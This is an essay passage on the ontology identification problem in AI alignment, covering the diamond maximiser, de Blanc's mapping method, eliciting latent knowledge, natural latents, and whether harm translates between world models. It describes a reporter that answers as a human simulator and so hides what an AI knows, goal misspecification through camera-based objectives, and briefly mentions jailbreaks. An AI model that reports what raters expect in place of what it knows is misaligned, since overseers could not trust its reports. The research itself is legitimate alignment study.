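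Some latent variables correspond to nothing. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy, but the question is still hard if the person's other values depend on them. Demski imagines people who explain most of their morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values without the explanation, drop both, or try to work out which values they would have held without believing in ghosts. They might not trust their first reaction, and they couldn't settle the choice by translating the word "ghost".

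Something similar could happen with harm. Suppose a user believes that breaking a promise to her dead grandfather would harm him. An assistant whose world model doesn't include ghosts might conclude that breaking the promise harms nobody. That may be true, but she may have other reasons for keeping the promise that she has never had to put into words.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard example of carrying a concept from an AI's old model to its new one is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website about AI alignment, uses diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If we can't carry even this concept from one model to another, we have little hope of doing so for harm.

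Imagine that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the machine's model, each atom has a number for its kind, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is kind 6. The programmers tell the machine to maximise the number of kind-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other kind-6 objects.

The machine's experiments then reveal the nucleus. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. Without one, the result depends on how the programmers built the machine. If it can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of the experiments will be that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its sensors. The machine will then try to increase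 the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer. It will place no value on diamonds in our world, because they contain no indivisible carbon atoms.

The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal through the machine's camera, since the format of the camera's signal doesn't change when the machine's model of physics does. But then the machine could achieve its goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera, which is the same mistake as giving the child the syrup.

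Even a successful rebinding can settle questions that nobody has considered. An atom of carbon-14 forms the same bonds as an atom of ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The old definition doesn't mention neutrons, so it leaves open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe persons as brains made of many parts, we have to decide how to treat an animal that has only some of those parts. Harm has similar cases. If we redescribe pain as activity in the nerves and brain, we have to decide whether an operation hurts an unconscious patient whose nerves respond to the knife.

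In the comments on Arbital's page, a critic argues that the problem arises only from the choice of example, because nobody expects to write an AI's goal by hand in the terms of a fixed physics. According to the critic, a system that learned from experience what a diamond is could use the same method to learn what a diamond is under a new theory. This fairly describes how developers build assistants, and it doesn't require the giant computer in the example. But the learned concept may not extend to the new theory in the way we want. Arbital's page also predicts trouble long before any new physics, because a system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds while its theory of matter stays the same.

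Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the name "ontology identification problem" covers several different problems. In some, the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as with atoms and nuclei. In others, the amount of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a gesture that is harmless in one culture is a grave insult in another. Both kinds of change can affect the concept of harm. A more detailed model of the liver changes the level of detail, while moving to a country where nobody tips waiters changes the context. Even a perfect translation between levels of detail would not help with a change of context.

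### De Blanc's map between two models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a mechanical way to carry a goal from one world model to another. An agent starts with a model that has a few possible states. The model specifies how each action changes the state and what the agent's sensors show in each state. The agent's goal is a function U that gives each of these states a value. The agent then replaces the model with a better one that has different states but the same actions and sensors.

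De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones. The value of a new state is then the average of U under those probabilities. He also needs a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly undo φ. With a good pair of maps, each model can stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, we could translate the present state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as using the new model directly. The two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches:

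Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the probabilities of moving from state to state after action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the probabilities of each sensor reading. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. A program searches for the maps that minimize the total.

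In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map that the program found was roughly this:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
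| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, as we would hope.

The match is good at the ends of the corridor and poor in the middle. In the new model, an agent that moves right from place 2 arrives at place 3. If we translate new place 2 into the old model, we get old place 2. Moving right from there leads to old place 3, which translates back to new place 4 with a probability of 72% and new place 3 with a probability of 28%. No map could get every move right, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

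This didn't matter for an agent that wanted to reach the end. But if its goal had been old place 2, the same map would give new place 2 a value of 1 and the middle of the corridor a value of about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the search for the best match, not from anyone's decision that the middle is half as good. As with carbon-14, we can't tell from the old goal whether the new value is right.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. The search can also stop before finding the best solution, so he ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the best result.

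The method is also limited because it matches states only by their role in each model, which brings back a version of Putnam's problem. For example, a lamp in a sealed room might have a button outside that toggles it on and off. An agent that can never see the lamp could swap "on" and "off" in the translation without changing any of its predictions. If its goal was to keep the lamp on, it would now try to keep it off.

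### A reporter that reads the AI's model

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, posed a related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI predicts what the cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show. The AI's internal states may carry information about whether the diamond is still there, but in terms that nobody understands. A second program, the reporter, reads these states and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

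Two different reporters could do perfectly in training. A direct translator puts the AI's own information about the diamond into words. A human simulator predicts what a person who watched the footage would say. The two agree on all the training cases because people got those right. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

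A reporter for harm could go wrong in the same way, by reporting what raters would call harmful. Choosing the simpler of two reporters that do equally well may not prevent this. The human simulator could well be the simpler one, because a direct translator may have to translate from a very large and unfamiliar model.

Suppose we had an automatic procedure that could take any such AI, together with some easy cases that people had labelled, and always produce a reporter with two properties:

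- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

One argument against the possibility of such a procedure is that its results would be implausibly good. We could add the reporter's new "yes" cases to the easy ones, train another AI and run the procedure again. If this kept working until no cases were left, a small set of easy questions would give us the right answer in every case, however strange.

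In some strange cases, whether a concept still applies depends on what we care about. Suppose a machine could replace every molecule in an object with its mirror image. A mirrored diamond would still be a good diamond, but a mirrored child would starve because her body couldn't use ordinary food, even if she seemed healthy in every examination. To know how far to extend "the diamond is safe" and "the child is healthy", a reporter would have to know why we value diamonds and children. It is hard to see where it could have learned this, because the easy cases contained only plain factual questions.

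This doesn't prove that the procedure is impossible. It assumes that we can always train another suitable AI for the next round, which may be false. A series of improvements can also go on forever without covering everything, for example if each new reporter handles only one more blank space at the end of a question. Repetition can't create information either, so if the process did reach the right answers, the original cases and the procedure's assumptions must already have determined them. In practice, errors would also build up. If each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be only 37%.

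The most practical reply is that a reporter doesn't need to answer every question. It could label the case of the mirrored child unclear, and a cautious system would carry out only plans that got a definite "yes". But the reporter would still have to detect that the case was unclear. Moving or turning a child does her no harm, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to treat mirroring differently.

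### Natural latents

All these difficulties would be smaller if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. According to this hypothesis, very different minds tend to form roughly the same concepts because their shared environment leads them to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent can be certain that a latent variable in its own model has a counterpart in another agent's model.

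Take a loaded die that lands on six 30% of the time, and divide 1,000 rolls into a first half and a second half. The die's bias, meaning how often it lands on each face, meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the bias, the first half tells us nothing more about the second. Someone who didn't know the bias could learn a lot about the second half from the first.
- Redundancy: we can work out the bias from either half alone. There might be 148 sixes in the first half and 155 in the second, which gives estimates of 29.6% and 31.0%. Both are close to 30% and far from a fair die's 16.7%.

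A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the two parts of the world and Λ is the natural latent, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero. H is the measure of uncertainty that Harding uses.

The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that give the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that in each model the agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

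Both halves of the rolls contain information about the bias, and Bob's model connects them only through his latent variable, so that variable must contain the information they share. But it could also be a complete record of the first half or of the second, since either record accounts for everything the two halves have in common. To be sure of a translation whichever record Bob uses, Alice needs a variable that she could recover from each half alone.

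The result also holds approximately. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone takes a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely, flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. The upper bound on the error grows with the number of parts, so it is better to treat 1,000 rolls as two large parts than as 1,000 small ones.

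Diamond may well pass this test. A chemist can tell how a stone's atoms are arranged by examining either half, and this arrangement explains why the halves are equally hard. A physicist who thinks in terms of nuclei and electrons also has to explain why the halves are alike. If she makes the same predictions about them as the chemist, her variables must determine whether the stone is diamond. The chemist can know this before anyone discovers the nucleus.

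However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that there is a practical way to find it, and the translation could be extremely complicated. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words go with which natural latents. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what they are observing and on how to divide it into parts, so it can't explain how their observations come to be about dice.

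I think the assumption of equal predictions is the most restrictive one for AI safety. We want advanced systems partly because they will predict better than we do. If the mother predicts that a child who looks well today will be well tomorrow, but the assistant predicts liver failure, the guarantee doesn't cover their models of the child's health. It applies to the parts of the world that people already predict as well as the AI does.

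### Are harm and intent natural latents?

Liver damage is a good candidate for a concept that can be carried between world models, because samples from two parts of the liver will often show the same disease, and the disease explains why they are alike. A local tipping custom is another, since we could learn it from restaurants on either side of town.

Harm itself is less likely to be a natural latent, because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. No part of the actual world records that, so we can't recover it from either half of the evidence alone. At best, harm is a function of several natural latents, such as injury, pain and custom, together with a choice of default for what would otherwise have happened. We could then translate the natural latents, but we would still have to supply the default.

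People's use of the word "harm" looks more like a natural latent. If we split a community into two large groups, we could probably work out the standards they share from either group's judgements. An AI that learned to predict these judgements would then have a variable from which those standards could be derived. But this variable would represent what the community judges harmful, and the thalidomide case shows that a whole community of doctors can be wrong.

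Whether user intent can be carried from one world model to another depends on how much the user does. If someone spends a month renovating a kitchen, each half of the work reveals her goal, and the goal explains why the halves fit together. A single sentence reveals far less. The parent's request for "the largest dose" left a 25% chance that her child had already drunk from the bottle, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. For a natural latent, the average uncertainty would have to be close to zero.

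### Yudkowsky's doubts and Wentworth's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that they disagree mostly because Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters, while Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view of AI concepts a probability of about 10–20%. He says that if it is right, a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate, because no AI could reliably represent what our instructions mean.

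In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky gives a more qualified view. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours less well when they concern what one can do with things, and least well when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. In one of his examples, an AI that never experiences effort may have no concept of "easy to understand", or may have seven different ones for seven ways of tackling a problem. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective. If he is right, an AI should learn our concept of liver damage more easily than our concept of a life that goes well, and the concept of harm depends on both.

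Another commenter replies that human minds are part of the environment too. An AI that has to predict what people do will benefit from representing what they value, and even what they say they value when they act otherwise. It could in principle learn how people think about effort without making any effort itself, much as a biologist can learn what frightens a mouse. This reply seems strong to me when an AI has a lot of evidence about people. But it shows only that the AI would model human values accurately, and such a model needn't influence its goals.

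Yudkowsky raises this second problem himself. Even if an AI's model contains a good translation of what its builders want, he doubts that present training methods can reliably make the AI aim at it, and he suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this. Wentworth replies that they probably agree here, because his hopes don't depend on those methods. He mentions one alternative, which is to find the part of a network that searches for plans and replace its target directly.

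### How precise is the concept we point to?

Replacing the target of a network's search works only if the network contains a good enough concept to use as the new target. A system learns to represent things only as precisely as its training requires, so developers might find its concept of harm, point its search at that concept, and still have a crude target, a problem called pointer resolution.

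For example, suppose a parent in 1750 asks whether a medicine will upset the balance of her child's humours, the four fluids that people then believed controlled health. Humours don't exist, so a doctor who knows modern medicine can't answer her literally. He could try to teach her modern medicine, or guess that she is worried about side effects and tell her about those. But if someone in 1750 had built a powerful machine with the goal of keeping people's humours in balance, the machine would have had no reason to make that guess.

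One remedy is to train the concept and the goal together. If training rewards avoiding harm at every stage, the system's concept of harm should become more precise as the system becomes more capable. But this requires a training signal that tracks harm itself, which careless raters can't supply.

Some people reply that language models have largely solved the problem. A model that predicts what people write has to learn what they mean, even by words for things that don't exist, such as vampires and humours. On this view, nobody needs to find the right state inside the model or write out a translation. We can tell the model in plain English to do what people would want if they were better informed, and let it interpret the instruction. Proponents also argue that science now overturns its basic concepts less often than it did in 1750, so today's concept of harm is less likely to need replacing.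 Critics answer that better predictions don't prove that our concepts match reality, and they worry particularly about consciousness and wellbeing, which science still explains poorly.

With language models, carrying a concept from a person's world model to an AI's looks much easier than it did when Wentworth described the pointers problem. But a language model may represent what a user wants without acting on it, as some of the models in Kwon's experiments did. The text around an instruction can also change how a model interprets it, as jailbreaks and role-play show.

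The reply helps less when a system moves from an old world model to a new one. Human writing can teach a language model how people use "harm" for injuries they already know about. But if a future system discovers a kind of damage to the body that no one has described, it will have to extend the concept by itself or describe what it has found in terms that people can judge.
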